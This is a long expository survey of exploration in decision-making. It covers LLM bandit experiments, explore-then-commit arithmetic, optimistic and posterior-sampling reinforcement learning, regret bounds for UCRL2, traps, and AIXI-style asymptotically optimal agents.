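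Binz and Schulz used a single prompt that required an immediate answer. Loya, Sinha and Futrell objected in *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities* (2023) that results from one prompt can mislead, and they varied the wording and the temperature. Letting the models reason step by step lowered their regret. GPT-3.5 did better than people when given a hint to compare average payouts. A hint to choose the less familiar machine made it seek information at the expense of reward, so it did worse than choosing at random.

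Loya and colleagues concluded that simple changes to the prompt produce a human-like balance between exploration and exploitation. Their evidence is that regret fell over the six choices. But a player who never explores on purpose can also improve after seeing more payouts, so falling regret doesn't show that a model responds to the number of choices left.

### A model trained on human choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on more than 10 million human choices from 160 experiments, including the Horizon Task. When Centaur played the task by itself, it scored about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8) and showed a similar level of directed exploration.

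Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, reran the task and compared how often Centaur and people chose the better machine in short and long games. Centaur predicted human choices well when it was given a person's previous choices. When it had to continue from its own choices, it did not reproduce the effect of the horizon, and its choices did not improve as much over the game as people's did.

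Both results can be true, because a model can have a human-like information bonus on average without adjusting its behavior to the horizon as people do. It is also easier to predict a person's choices than to play the game well. Namazova and colleagues point out that a rule that repeats the last choice can predict most of a person's choices in a game where the better machine changes once. But when the rule plays on its own, it tends to stay with the old machine after the change.

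### Longer games

Six choices may be too few to make exploration worthwhile for a model that already reads averages well. Longer games would then be a fairer test, but models explore too little in those too. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model had 50 rounds to delegate work to either of two other agents, one of which was better. The models usually settled on one agent within the first few rounds and kept it until the end, and in many runs it was the worse one. A standard algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty tried both agents and then mostly used the better one.

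*EconEvals* (2025) found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro explored very little in a purchasing task, even when the prompt gave the total number of attempts, 100. Not knowing how long the task would last therefore couldn't be the whole explanation. *Failing to Explore* (2026) varied the number of tries a model received. At every budget, simple strategies that explored first and exploited later beat the models. In a search for the highest point of a hidden landscape, a small model often settled on a minor peak early and spent most of its remaining tries nearby.

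Raising the temperature easily makes choices more varied, but *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that it mainly changed surface behavior, and the models still learned slowly and stuck closely to their preferences. Telling a model directly to explore is more effective. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models given only a general goal often committed early to poor options, while those given explicit instructions to explore did better, though they still struggled when the options were close in value. Like ε-greedy exploration, such an instruction doesn't by itself adjust to the number of choices left, so it could help in a game of 100 rounds and hurt in a game of one.

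A model's habits can also be mistaken for a response to the game. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that the options' names bias how models explore them. Because the Horizon Task compares short and long games, it cancels out any habit that is equally strong in both. It can't rule out a habit triggered by the words "six additional rounds", and a model's training data may have included descriptions of the task and its usual results. Prior knowledge is sometimes useful, though. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) found that models helped explore large sets of options with meaningful descriptions by suggesting good candidates.

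### What reasoning changes

Models that reason at length before answering explore more like people in some games. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that basic models relied more on random exploration and less on directed exploration than people did. Turning on reasoning increased directed exploration and lowered regret. Some models came close to human behavior with two machines whose payouts stayed the same, but even the reasoning models showed almost no directed exploration with four machines whose payouts drifted. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared models and people in a game about combining elements to discover new ones. Most models did worse than people, with the exception of OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

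These comparisons do not show whether reasoning helps a model decide what to find out or only helps it interpret what it has found. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated the two skills in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. Their game has four buttons that flash red or green. One flashes red 90% of the time and the others 50%. A player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, then guesses which one is biased. Only the final guess counts, so exploring never reduces the player's reward.

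Extended reasoning reduced the losses from poor interpretation by 10.9 percentage points on average, but those from poor choice of buttons by only 3.0. Several reasoning models interpreted the evidence at least as well as people. Every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one. Since pressing a button gave up no reward, a reluctance to sacrifice reward can't explain this weakness.

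Reasoning can also produce plans to explore that the model doesn't carry out. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) used a second language model to rate how strongly each model's reasoning expressed an intention to explore. Among reasoning models, the ratings didn't correlate with how rare or novel the chosen options were, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground the choices covered. All three correlations became positive when the models had a tool that estimated their uncertainty. The standard formula for the Horizon Task also needs information about uncertainty, because a player must know which machine is less familiar to give it a bonus.

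Most of these newer tests don't give a model the same first choice with different numbers of choices left. They show that models often explore too little in long games, but they don't show whether the newest reasoning models would explore less in short ones.

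## Learning one environment over many episodes or in a single unbroken run

The arithmetic for single plays on a slot machine also applies when an agent chooses a strategy for a whole episode. Suppose one of two strategies earns 0.2 more per episode on average, but the agent doesn't know which, and the reward of a single episode has a standard deviation of 1. There are *K* episodes of *H* steps each. The agent keeps to one strategy within an episode, so it can use what it learns only in later episodes. The value of a test therefore depends on *K* and not directly on *H*.

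In the simplest plan, explore-then-commit, the agent tries each of two strategies *m* times, then uses the one with the higher average reward for the remaining *K* − 2*m* episodes. Researchers judge such a plan by its regret, the reward it loses over the whole run compared with always acting optimally.

Let Δ be the difference of 0.2. Half of the trials use the worse strategy, which loses *m*Δ. The gap between the two observed averages has a mean of Δ and a variance of 2/*m*, and for normally distributed rewards the chance that it favors the wrong strategy is at most exp(−*m*Δ²/4). A wrong commitment loses Δ in every remaining episode, so

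regret ≤ *m*Δ + *K*Δ exp(−*m*Δ²/4).

One more trial of each strategy raises the first term by Δ and lowers the second by about *K*Δ × (Δ²/4) × exp(−*m*Δ²/4). The sum is smallest where these two changes are equal, which gives

*m* = (4/Δ²) ln(*K*Δ²/4).

For Δ = 0.2 this is 100 ln(*K*/100), with a minimum of one trial each.

| Episodes (*K*) | Trials of each strategy (*m*) | Share of the run spent on trials | *m* by a closer approximation |
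|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2% | 7 |
| 1,000 | 231 | 46% | 103 |
| 10,000 | 461 | 9% | 283 |
| 100,000 | 691 | 1.4% | 486 |

With 100 episodes, a difference of 0.2 is hardly worth detecting, because an agent that picks a strategy blindly loses only 10 points on average. Beyond 1,000 episodes, each tenfold increase in *K* adds 230 trials of each strategy. Committing to the worse strategy then loses ten times as much reward, but the extra trials make the bound on the probability of that mistake ten times smaller. Total exploration therefore grows with the logarithm of *K*, and its share of the run shrinks.

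The formula recommends too many trials in long runs because it uses an upper bound on the chance of error. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) gives a closer approximation for normally distributed rewards, which is used in the last column. With 1,000 episodes, using this approximation lowers the expected regret from about 48 to 33.

### Why committing is wasteful

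An agent that fixes the number of trials in advance stops at that number however clear the results are. If it knows that the difference is 0.2 but not which strategy is better, it can instead alternate between them until one has a large enough lead in total reward. In the version that Garivier and colleagues analyze, the required lead is 18.4 points with 1,000 episodes and 30 with 10,000, so the agent needs stronger evidence in a longer run. For very large *K*, using a required lead instead of a fixed number of trials reduces regret from about 4 ln(*K*)/Δ to ln(*K*)/Δ.

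An agent that never commits can halve the regret again, because it can still switch if the strategy that looked better during the trials does worse later. Avoiding commitment also halves the regret when the agent doesn't know the size of the difference, from about 4 ln(*K*)/Δ for the best explore-then-commit plans to 2 ln(*K*)/Δ for the best plans without a commitment.

Although these formulas grow without limit as Δ shrinks, the regret from a difference of Δ is at most *K*Δ over the run. Regret is largest, of order √*K*, when the difference is around 1/√*K*, which is just too small to detect reliably in *K* episodes. Regret therefore grows with ln *K* for a particular environment, but the best guarantee covering every environment of a given size grows with √*K*.

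### A corridor that defeats random actions

An agent in an environment with many states can't test every policy separately. With two actions in each of 20 states, there are about a million policies that assign one action to each state. Policies overlap, so what the agent learns about one state helps it evaluate every policy that passes through that state, but the states worth learning about are difficult to reach.

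In one example, an agent starts every episode at the left end of a corridor. An episode lasts *N* steps, and the only reward, worth 1, lies *N* steps to the right. A single step to the left puts the reward out of reach for that episode. An agent that moves at random succeeds with probability 1/2ᴺ, so it needs 2ᴺ episodes on average for its first success, which is about 1,000 for a corridor of 10 steps, a million for 20 and a billion for 30.

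ε-greedy does no better, because every estimate is zero until the first success and the agent has nothing to be greedy about. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) makes this argument for a similar chain of states and extends it to Boltzmann exploration, which chooses actions with higher estimates more often. A small reward at the left end makes matters worse, since the agent soon learns to prefer going left.

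*More Efficient Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Sampling* (2024) reports experiments on a chain of this kind, with a reward of 0.001 at the left end and 1 at the right. The baseline methods performed drastically worse as the chain grew. Each run had 100,000 steps and each episode lasted nine steps more than the number of states, so longer chains also meant fewer episodes, with about 5,300 for 10 states and about 1,700 for 50.

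### Optimism and visit counts

An optimistic agent treats anything it has seldom tried as if it were as good as the evidence allows. It commonly does this by adding a bonus to each action's estimated value. The bonus shrinks with the number of visits *n*, often in proportion to 1/√*n*, because the error of an average shrinks at that rate. A bonus of 1 after the first visit falls to 0.5 after four visits and 0.1 after a hundred. If the optimistic estimate is right, the agent collects a high reward; otherwise, the visit lowers the estimate and the agent turns to something else.

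The corridor has *N* cells from which the agent can move left or right, so the agent has 2*N* moves to test. Suppose each move always has the same effect and the agent knows this. Until it finds the reward, an untried move is always within reach, and an optimistic agent heads for one. Every failed episode therefore tests at least one new move, and the agent finds the reward within 2*N* episodes. For a corridor of 20 steps, that is at most 40 episodes instead of a million.

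The agent must include future bonuses in its plans. If it counted only the bonus for its next move, it would have no reason to cross six familiar cells to reach an untried move in the seventh. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) defines deep exploration as the use of methods that consider what an action will allow the agent to learn later. An agent using these methods may accept losses over several steps to gain information only at the end.

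Visit counts are useful only if the agent sees the same states repeatedly. In a video game, the exact same screen may never reappear, which is one reason researchers developed learned novelty bonuses.

### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling extends Thompson sampling from slot machines to environments with many states. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one possible environment at random from its current beliefs, works out the best policy for that environment and follows it until the episode ends.

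Suppose the agent knows the corridor's layout and the small reward at the left end, but thinks there is only a 10% chance of a large reward at the right end. In one episode out of ten, on average, it draws an environment that contains the large reward and walks all the way to the right end to check. The first check therefore takes ten episodes on average, however long the corridor is. This deep exploration depends on keeping one draw for the whole episode. If the agent made a new draw at every step, it would need to draw the large reward *N* times in a row, which has probability 0.1ᴺ.

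Sampling and solving a complete environment is impractical for large problems, so Osband and colleagues sample a plausible value function, which estimates the future reward from each action in each state. This also works with neural networks, and the randomness still favors actions whose value is uncertain.

Like Thompson sampling on slot machines, optimism and posterior sampling don't calculate the value of information over the remaining episodes, so the agent may still explore in the last one. A Bayes-optimal agent would avoid this waste, but Osband and colleagues point out that the computation needed to find its policy grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Some misplaced exploration is acceptable in low-regret methods because the total reward lost to it over a long run remains small.

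### Regret with and without resets

Because a continuing task of *T* steps doesn't reset every *H* steps, the agent's policy can't be repeatedly compared with the best policy from the same starting position. The benchmark is instead the highest average reward per step that any policy can sustain.

Regret then also depends on how long it takes to get from place to place. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the diameter *D* to measure this. The quickest policy for getting from one state to another takes some average number of steps, and *D* is the largest of these averages over all pairs of states. In a continuing corridor whose ends are *N* steps apart, *D* is *N* if every move succeeds and 2*N* if every move has a 50% chance of leaving the agent where it was.

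Let *S* be the number of states and *A* the number of actions in each state, with each step's reward between 0 and 1. The standard bounds below omit constant and logarithmic factors.

| | Repeated episodes | One continuing run |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | *K* episodes of *H* steps | *T* steps |
| Worst-case regret that no algorithm can avoid | *H*√(*SAK*) | √(*DSAT*) |
| Guarantee for one algorithm | *H*√(*HSAK*), randomized value functions | *DS*√(*AT*), UCRL2 |

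The guarantee for randomized value functions holds on average over a particular prior, so it isn't exactly comparable with the worst-case guarantee above. Other optimistic algorithms reach *H*√(*SAK*) when *K* is large enough.

More states and actions raise regret because the agent has more to test. Total regret also grows with the number of episodes, *K*, but only in proportion to √*K*, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves the average loss per episode. If an agent made a fixed share of its moves at random, its average loss would level off instead.

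The two lower bounds have the same structure. Replacing the diameter *D* with the episode length *H*, and *T* with the episodic run's total of *HK* steps, turns √(*DSAT*) into *H*√(*SAK*). Episode length and diameter both measure how long a mistake can last. In an episodic task, a mistake can reduce rewards only until the episode ends, while in a continuing run it may take *D* steps to undo.

### How UCRL2 explores without resets

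UCRL2 is the optimistic algorithm that Jaksch and colleagues designed for continuing runs. It repeats four steps:

1. From the visits so far, estimate the reward of each action in each state and the probabilities of where it leads.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate. All environments within these margins count as plausible.
3. Among the plausible environments, find the one with the highest achievable average reward and work out a nearly optimal policy for it.
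4. Follow this policy until the visits to some action in some state have doubled, then start again.

The original paper calls each of these rounds an episode, but the environment doesn't reset between them. The doubling rule makes the rounds longer as experience accumulates. In a million steps, the count for any one action in any one state can double only about 20 times, so the algorithm rarely changes its policy late in the run. Keeping the same policy gives it time to reach distant states instead of turning around whenever an estimate shifts.

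The margins in step 2 depend on the length of the run, *T*. UCRL2 allows its guarantee to fail with probability δ, and Jaksch and colleagues set δ to 1/(3*T*) to bound expected regret. A longer run therefore requires a smaller δ and wider margins, so the algorithm tests more before it rules anything out.

The guarantee is very loose in practice. For a corridor of ten cells with two actions and a diameter of 9, the paper's formula guarantees with 95% confidence that the average loss per step is below 0.1 only after about 100 billion steps. Such bounds are better evidence of how regret grows than of how long an agent needs to learn.

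*Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) proved a tighter bound of √(*D*Γ*SAT*) for a version of UCRL2, where Γ is the largest number of states that any one action can lead to. This bound is close to the lower bound when each action can lead to only a few states.

In a single fixed environment, regret can again grow only logarithmically with the run's length. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) bounds the constant in front of ln *T* by 16*SAD*³/*g*² when rewards are 0 or 1, where *g* measures the gap in average reward between optimal and suboptimal policies. An environment can therefore require much more exploration if it is slow to cross (large *D*) or if a worse policy is nearly as good as the best (small *g*).

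All these results apply to agents that can keep a separate record for every state. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that precise guarantees still exist only for relatively basic settings, and that even some of those were settled very recently.

### Traps and what a reset is worth

A reset returns the agent to the same starting conditions, which makes strategies easier to compare. In a continuing run, the results of a new strategy depend partly on where the old one left the agent. A reset also lets the agent undo a bad choice, as it did in the maze with one-way doors. No learner can guarantee low regret without some way to recover from such choices.

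Suppose an agent starts in a safe room that gives a reward of 0.5 per step. A door leads to another room and locks behind the agent. The other room gives a reward of either 1 or 0 per step, and the agent can't find out which without going in.

Let *q* be the probability that the agent opens the door during the first half of a run of *T* steps. *q* is the same in both cases because the agent learns nothing about the other room while it stays in the safe one.

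- If the other room pays nothing, an agent that has gone in loses 0.5 in each of the last *T*/2 steps. Its expected regret is at least *qT*/4.
- If the other room pays 1, an agent that has stayed out has lost 0.5 in each of the first *T*/2 steps. Its expected regret is at least (1 − *q*)*T*/4.

These two amounts add up to *T*/4, so at least one of them is *T*/8 or more. Whatever rule the agent follows, there is therefore an environment in which its regret grows in proportion to the length of the run, so its average loss per step never approaches zero.

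An agent with a prior can still maximize its expected reward. If the other room is rich with probability *p*, opening the door immediately yields an average reward of *p* per step, so the agent should do it only if *p* is above ½. A longer run doesn't change this, because the possible gain and loss grow together.

The calculation changes if the agent returns to the safe room after every episode, remembers what it found and counts the rewards of all *K* episodes. It loses 0.5*H* once if the other room is worthless, but gains 0.5*H* in every episode, including the first, if the room is rich. Opening the door is worthwhile if *Kp* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/(*K* + 1). This threshold does not depend on the length of the episodes. It is ½ for a single run of 1,000 steps and about 1% for 100 episodes of 10 steps, even though both contain 1,000 rewards. With 100 episodes, opening the door can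 therefore be worthwhile even if the other room is probably worthless.

The usual theory excludes traps by assuming a finite diameter, which means the agent can get from any state to any other. Jaksch and colleagues write that this seems necessary for interesting regret bounds. The assumption is harder to justify for agents designed to handle every computable environment, since some of those environments contain traps.

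A state that the agent can never reach also makes the diameter infinite, though with milder consequences. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives an example in which the agent can collect an average reward of ½ per step or keep trying an action that has a small probability ε of leading to a state with a reward of 1 per step. If ε is 0.001, the diameter is 1,000, and the agent collects more reward in a long run if it keeps trying. If ε is zero, every attempt is wasted. However many attempts fail, the agent can't tell whether ε is zero or just very small. The paper proves that, without prior knowledge, an algorithm that learns efficiently when the state is reachable can't keep its regret logarithmic when it isn't. The regret of the paper's own algorithm, TUCRL, grew with √*T* when the state was unreachable.

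### Planning further ahead as the run continues

Posterior sampling draws a possible environment from its posterior at the start of each episode, so in a continuing run it needs another rule for when to draw. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (Xu, Dong and Van Roy, 2022) presents an algorithm that makes a new draw with probability 1 − γ at each step and otherwise keeps its current policy. Each policy is the best one for the drawn environment with future rewards discounted by γ. This divides the run into artificial episodes that last 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, but the agent stays in its current state when a new one begins.

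In the two-machine problem, γ was part of what the gambler wanted. Here the objective is the undiscounted reward over all *T* steps, and γ is only a setting of the algorithm. A low γ makes policies shortsighted. A high γ makes the agent follow each policy for longer, even when it comes from a mistaken draw. To balance the two, Xu and colleagues set γ to 1 − √(*SA*/*T*). For 20 states and two actions, this gives:

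| Steps in the run (*T*) | γ | Average steps between draws | Expected number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.9 | 10 | about 400 |
| 400,000 | 0.99 | 100 | about 4,000 |
| 40,000,000 | 0.999 | 1,000 | about 40,000 |

In a run a hundred times as long, the agent makes ten times as many draws and follows each for ten times as long. As with explore-then-commit, it starts more experiments in total but less often.

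The resulting regret is of order τ*S*√(*AT*), where τ is the reward averaging time, a measure of how much a good policy's total reward can differ from its long-run average reward times the number of steps. If γ stayed fixed, the average loss per step wouldn't fall to zero, because the policies would remain shortsighted however much the agent learned. Raising γ during the run solves this problem and doesn't require the agent to know *T*.

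*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) applies the same idea to Q-learning, which updates an estimate of each action's future reward after every step. The agent has one continuous stream of experience and no information about when it will stop. Over time, it increases its discount factor and its optimism so that it can compete with policies that take longer and longer to evaluate.

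In one example, each customer at a service station pays $1. Fast service costs $0.50 per step and slow service is free, but new customers arrive less often if any of the last dozen had a long wait. Always serving fast earns the maximum of $0.50 per step, but an agent that tries fast service only briefly pays for it and stops before the station's reputation has fully recovered. Two simpler agents started with slow service and never changed. The optimistic agent eventually learned that its speed affected future arrivals, and its average reward improved.

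### Long episodes don't require more episodes

A longer episode gives an agent more decisions to get right, so it might seem that the agent should also need more episodes to learn. In the corridor, an agent that acts at random does. But for agents that explore well, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, proved a regret bound of

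√(*SAK*) + *S*⁸*A*³,

up to logarithms of *S*, *A*, *K* and the allowed chance of failure. The episode length *H* doesn't appear at all. The result assumes that the environment follows the same rules at every step and that an episode's total reward is at most 1. This second condition explains why the factor *H* in the earlier bound is missing from the first term: it came from allowing a reward of up to 1 at every step.

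Earlier algorithms with the same dependence on *S*, *A* and *K* still had regret that grew with the logarithm of *H*, partly because the best achievable reward depends on how many steps remain. An episode of a million steps therefore seems to require a million separate sets of estimates. Zhou and colleagues use the fact that the best achievable reward never decreases when more steps remain. If they round these values down to multiples of 0.1, the value of each state can fall at most ten times as the episode runs out. With ten states, there are then at most 101 different sets of rounded values, however long the episode is. Rounding alone would add too much error, so the full proof treats values close to the average separately.

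The second term makes the result mainly theoretical for now. With ten states and two actions, *S*⁸*A*³ is 800 million. An agent can't lose more than 1 per episode under these assumptions, so the bound is uninformative until there are more than 800 million episodes.

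## Whether an agent with an endless future ever stops exploring

The regret bounds for continuing runs apply to environments with a fixed set of states that the agent can revisit. AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, needs neither assumption. Its prior covers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. At each step, AIXI updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward, including any later reward it could gain from what it learns. This makes it Bayes-optimal over all computable environments. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so researchers use it to study what an ideal learner would do.

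According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI solves the trade-off between exploration and exploitation implicitly. It explores only when it expects the information to be useful and stops once it is certain enough, whereas a novelty bonus rewards exploration whether or not it is useful. But AIXI can stop exploring too early, and whether any agent can avoid this depends partly on how far ahead it looks.

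### Calculating the effective horizon

Let γₜ be the weight of the reward at step *t*, and Γₜ the total weight of all rewards from step *t* onward. The effective horizon at step *t* is the smallest number of steps *k* that leaves at most a share ε of this weight for later:

*H*ₜ(ε) = min {*k* : Γₜ₊ₖ / Γₜ ≤ ε}.

With geometric discounting, γₜ = γᵗ, so Γₜ₊ₖ / Γₜ = γᵏ and the horizon is ln ε / ln γ, rounded up. For γ = 0.99, the horizon is 299 steps if ε is 5% and 459 if ε is 1%. The usual approximation, 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps, covers only 63% of the weight.

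The result does not depend on the current step *t*, so an agent with geometric discounting looks equally far ahead throughout its life. With other weights, the horizon grows with age. The table uses ε = 5%.

| Weight of the reward at step *t* | Horizon at step 100 | Horizon at step 10,000 | Horizon at step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99ᵗ | 299 | 299 | 299 |
| e^(−√*t*)/√*t* | about 69 | about 608 | about 6,000 |
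| 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) | 1,900 | 190,000 | 19,000,000 |

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, allow for growing horizons partly because people generally become less short-sighted as they get older.

### Why AIXI can stop too early

Lattimore and Hutter judge an agent by its value, which is its expected discounted reward from the current step onward, divided by Γₜ. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does the value. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment under consideration, the gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

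Both standards are much weaker than low regret because they compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent that has locked itself in a room with no rewards meets both, since no policy could do better from there.

AIXI still fails to meet them in general. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with a Bayesian agent that considers far fewer environments than AIXI does. A safe action always gives a reward of ½. A risky action either always gives 0, which has prior probability ½, or gives 0 before some step *i* and 1 from then on. The prior probability of each *i* is 1/(2(*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)), which is ¼ for *i* = 0 and 1/12 for *i* = 1. The discount factor is 0.9.

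Always playing safe has a value of 0.5. Trying the risky action at step 0 and returning to the safe one if it fails has a value of

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

so the agent should explore at some point. Now suppose it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103. Even if the agent could count on the maximum reward forever in every other case, another test would be worth at most

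102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 = 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The same bound rules out another test after a failure at step 9 or later. If the risky action starts to pay only after the agent's last test, the agent never finds out and earns half of what it could from then on.

This agent resembles a gambler who gives up on the better slot machine after a few unlucky plays, except that the agent's observations were accurate when it made them. Laurent Orseau, who proved that AIXI can fail in this way, calls it the "good enough effect". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a version of the proof for every prior that assigns some weight to each computable environment.

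The proof considers an environment where exploiting gives a reward of ½ and each attempt to explore leads to zero reward for almost the whole effective horizon. If the agent kept exploring, its value would fall close to zero each time. A Bayesian agent's forecasts of its own rewards become accurate, so it would predict this drop. But it gives some fixed weight to the true environment, where exploiting would yield ½, so its forecast for the best policy can't fall close to zero. This contradiction means that the agent must eventually stop exploring. Some other computable environment looks the same until then but afterward offers a large reward for exploring, which the agent misses.

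Orseau's result shows that a better prior can't eliminate AIXI's failure, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) attributes to the choice of a bad prior. A bad prior can still make the failure much worse. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) point out that such a prior can keep the agent following almost any policy that yields some reward.

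Leike explains that in simpler environments, with finitely many states and no traps, a Bayes-optimal agent becomes strongly optimal if its effective horizon grows without limit, but may not if the horizon stays bounded. Exploring such an environment to a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps. As the horizon grows, those steps take up a smaller share of it, so exploring eventually becomes worthwhile.

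### Exploring forever in bursts

If the class of environments includes every computable one, finding a reward can require a search of any length. In Lattimore and Hutter's main example, "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives nothing. In a second environment, after a long enough run of consecutive downs, every later down gives a reward of 1. An agent can't distinguish the two environments by trying down even a thousand separate times.

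The length of the necessary run depends on the discount function. For γ = 0.99, a run of 29 steps contains just over a quarter of the discounted weight. In the first environment, starting such a run lowers the agent's value from 0.5 to 0.37. In an environment where 29 downs unlock the reward, the same run is worth 0.75. An agent that stops making runs of this length can miss a large gain, so a weakly optimal agent has to make them infinitely often.

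Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that never stops exploring. Most of the time, it follows the best policy for the first environment on its list that is consistent with everything it has seen. At step *k* it also starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/*k*, and the burst lasts about ln *k* steps. In the first million steps, it makes about 14 bursts, or roughly a hundred random actions. The number of random actions grows without limit, but the fraction of steps that are random shrinks to zero. With geometric discounting, this agent is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

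The guarantee applies only in the infinite limit. With natural logarithms, the bursts don't reach 299 steps until around step 10¹³⁰. No computer could run the agent exactly, either. For any computable deterministic agent, a computable environment can include a copy of the agent, use the copy to predict its next action, and reward only the other actions. No such agent is therefore even weakly optimal.

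When the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, as in the table's last row, even an uncomputable deterministic agent can't be weakly optimal. At step *t*, it may need to explore until step 2*t* to unlock a reward that matters to it. If going down gives slightly less reward than going up, each burst of exploration lowers the average value over the run so far by at least a sixteenth of the loss per step, however late it comes. The agent must either accept these losses infinitely often or risk missing the reward. If the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, as in the second row, the bursts can still take up a share of its steps that shrinks toward zero.

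Other methods also explore for whole horizons at a time. Leike and colleagues use Thompson sampling over whole environments, drawing a new environment after each effective horizon. The expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value then shrinks to zero. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) discusses BayesExp, which adds bursts of information-seeking to AIXI and is weakly optimal.

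### How an inquisitive agent avoids the impossibility theorem

Lattimore and Hutter also proved that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal in every computable environment. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) presented an agent that achieves this by choosing some of its actions at random, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. Inq also needs a bounded effective horizon, but that doesn't explain why the two results differ, since the earlier theorem also covers discounts with bounded horizons, such as γ = 0.99.

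Whenever a deterministic policy starts a long exploratory run, its value at that step falls by a fixed amount. Its value can therefore approach the optimum only if it eventually stops making such runs. The proof takes a step after which the policy makes no more of them and constructs an environment that rewards a run started later.

A random policy need not have such a step. Suppose an agent explores at step *t* with probability 1/*t*, which approaches zero as *t* grows. At step one million, the chance that it explores at all within the next 299 steps is about 0.03%, so exploration barely lowers its value. Yet on average it will explore about seven more times before step one billion, another seven before step one trillion, and so on without end.

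Random single actions at this rate aren't enough, because in some environments an agent can learn important facts only at extremely rare moments. Inq therefore explores more when it expects to learn more. It calculates how much it expects each possible "expedition", of any length *m*, to change its beliefs about which environment it is in. It takes the next step of an expedition with a probability proportional to this expected information gain, up to a maximum of 1/(*m*²(*m* + 1)). For a three-step expedition the maximum is 1/36. Inq decides again at each step whether to continue, so it completes such an expedition with a probability of at most 1 in 46,656.

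Inq's prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty, so the expected information gain from every expedition falls to zero, and so does the total probability of exploring. By the time it rarely explores, Inq can predict the results of any course of action over a fixed number of steps. If its horizon keeps growing, however, it might not learn fast enough to predict as far ahead as it needs to. Cohen and colleagues suspect that strong optimality is impossible in that case, but leave the question open.

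In experiments, an approximate version of Inq that plans only six steps ahead had to search a grid for a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. On a 10 × 10 grid it did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20 × 20 grid it did better than Thompson sampling, probably because the Thompson sampling agent acted at random whenever the dispenser in its sampled environment was too far away to plan for.

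Exploring at a fixed rate is simpler, but the agent permanently loses some reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) examines Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts the value of its own actions, and reports that an earlier proof of its asymptotic optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. Adding ε-greedy exploration allows a sound proof of a weaker result, that the agent comes within some distance of the optimum that depends on the exploration rate.

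### The danger of trying everything

The 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues proves that a strongly optimal agent must try every computable plan of finite length infinitely often, provided the agent could start the plan from some recurring situation. Suppose the agent tries such a plan only *n* times. There is another computable environment that is identical until attempt *n* + 1 and gives the maximum reward forever afterward. The agent would never make that attempt, so it would not be optimal in that environment.

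Some of those plans may destroy the agent. If each attempt has a 1% chance of doing so, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. By the theorem, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents. Both theorems assume that the agent cannot get near-maximal reward forever in the true environment, but Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent try everything even without this assumption.

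"Incapacitated" is a broad term here. It applies even to a chess program, which nobody would call disabled just because it can't destroy itself by playing chess. Cohen and colleagues use the word because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it became unable to destroy itself. The theorem also gives no time frame, so a designer can't use it to work out how much exploration is safe in the first year. It does rule out asymptotic optimality as a goal for an agent that must survive indefinitely in a dangerous environment, which makes AIXI's willingness to stop exploring look more reasonable.

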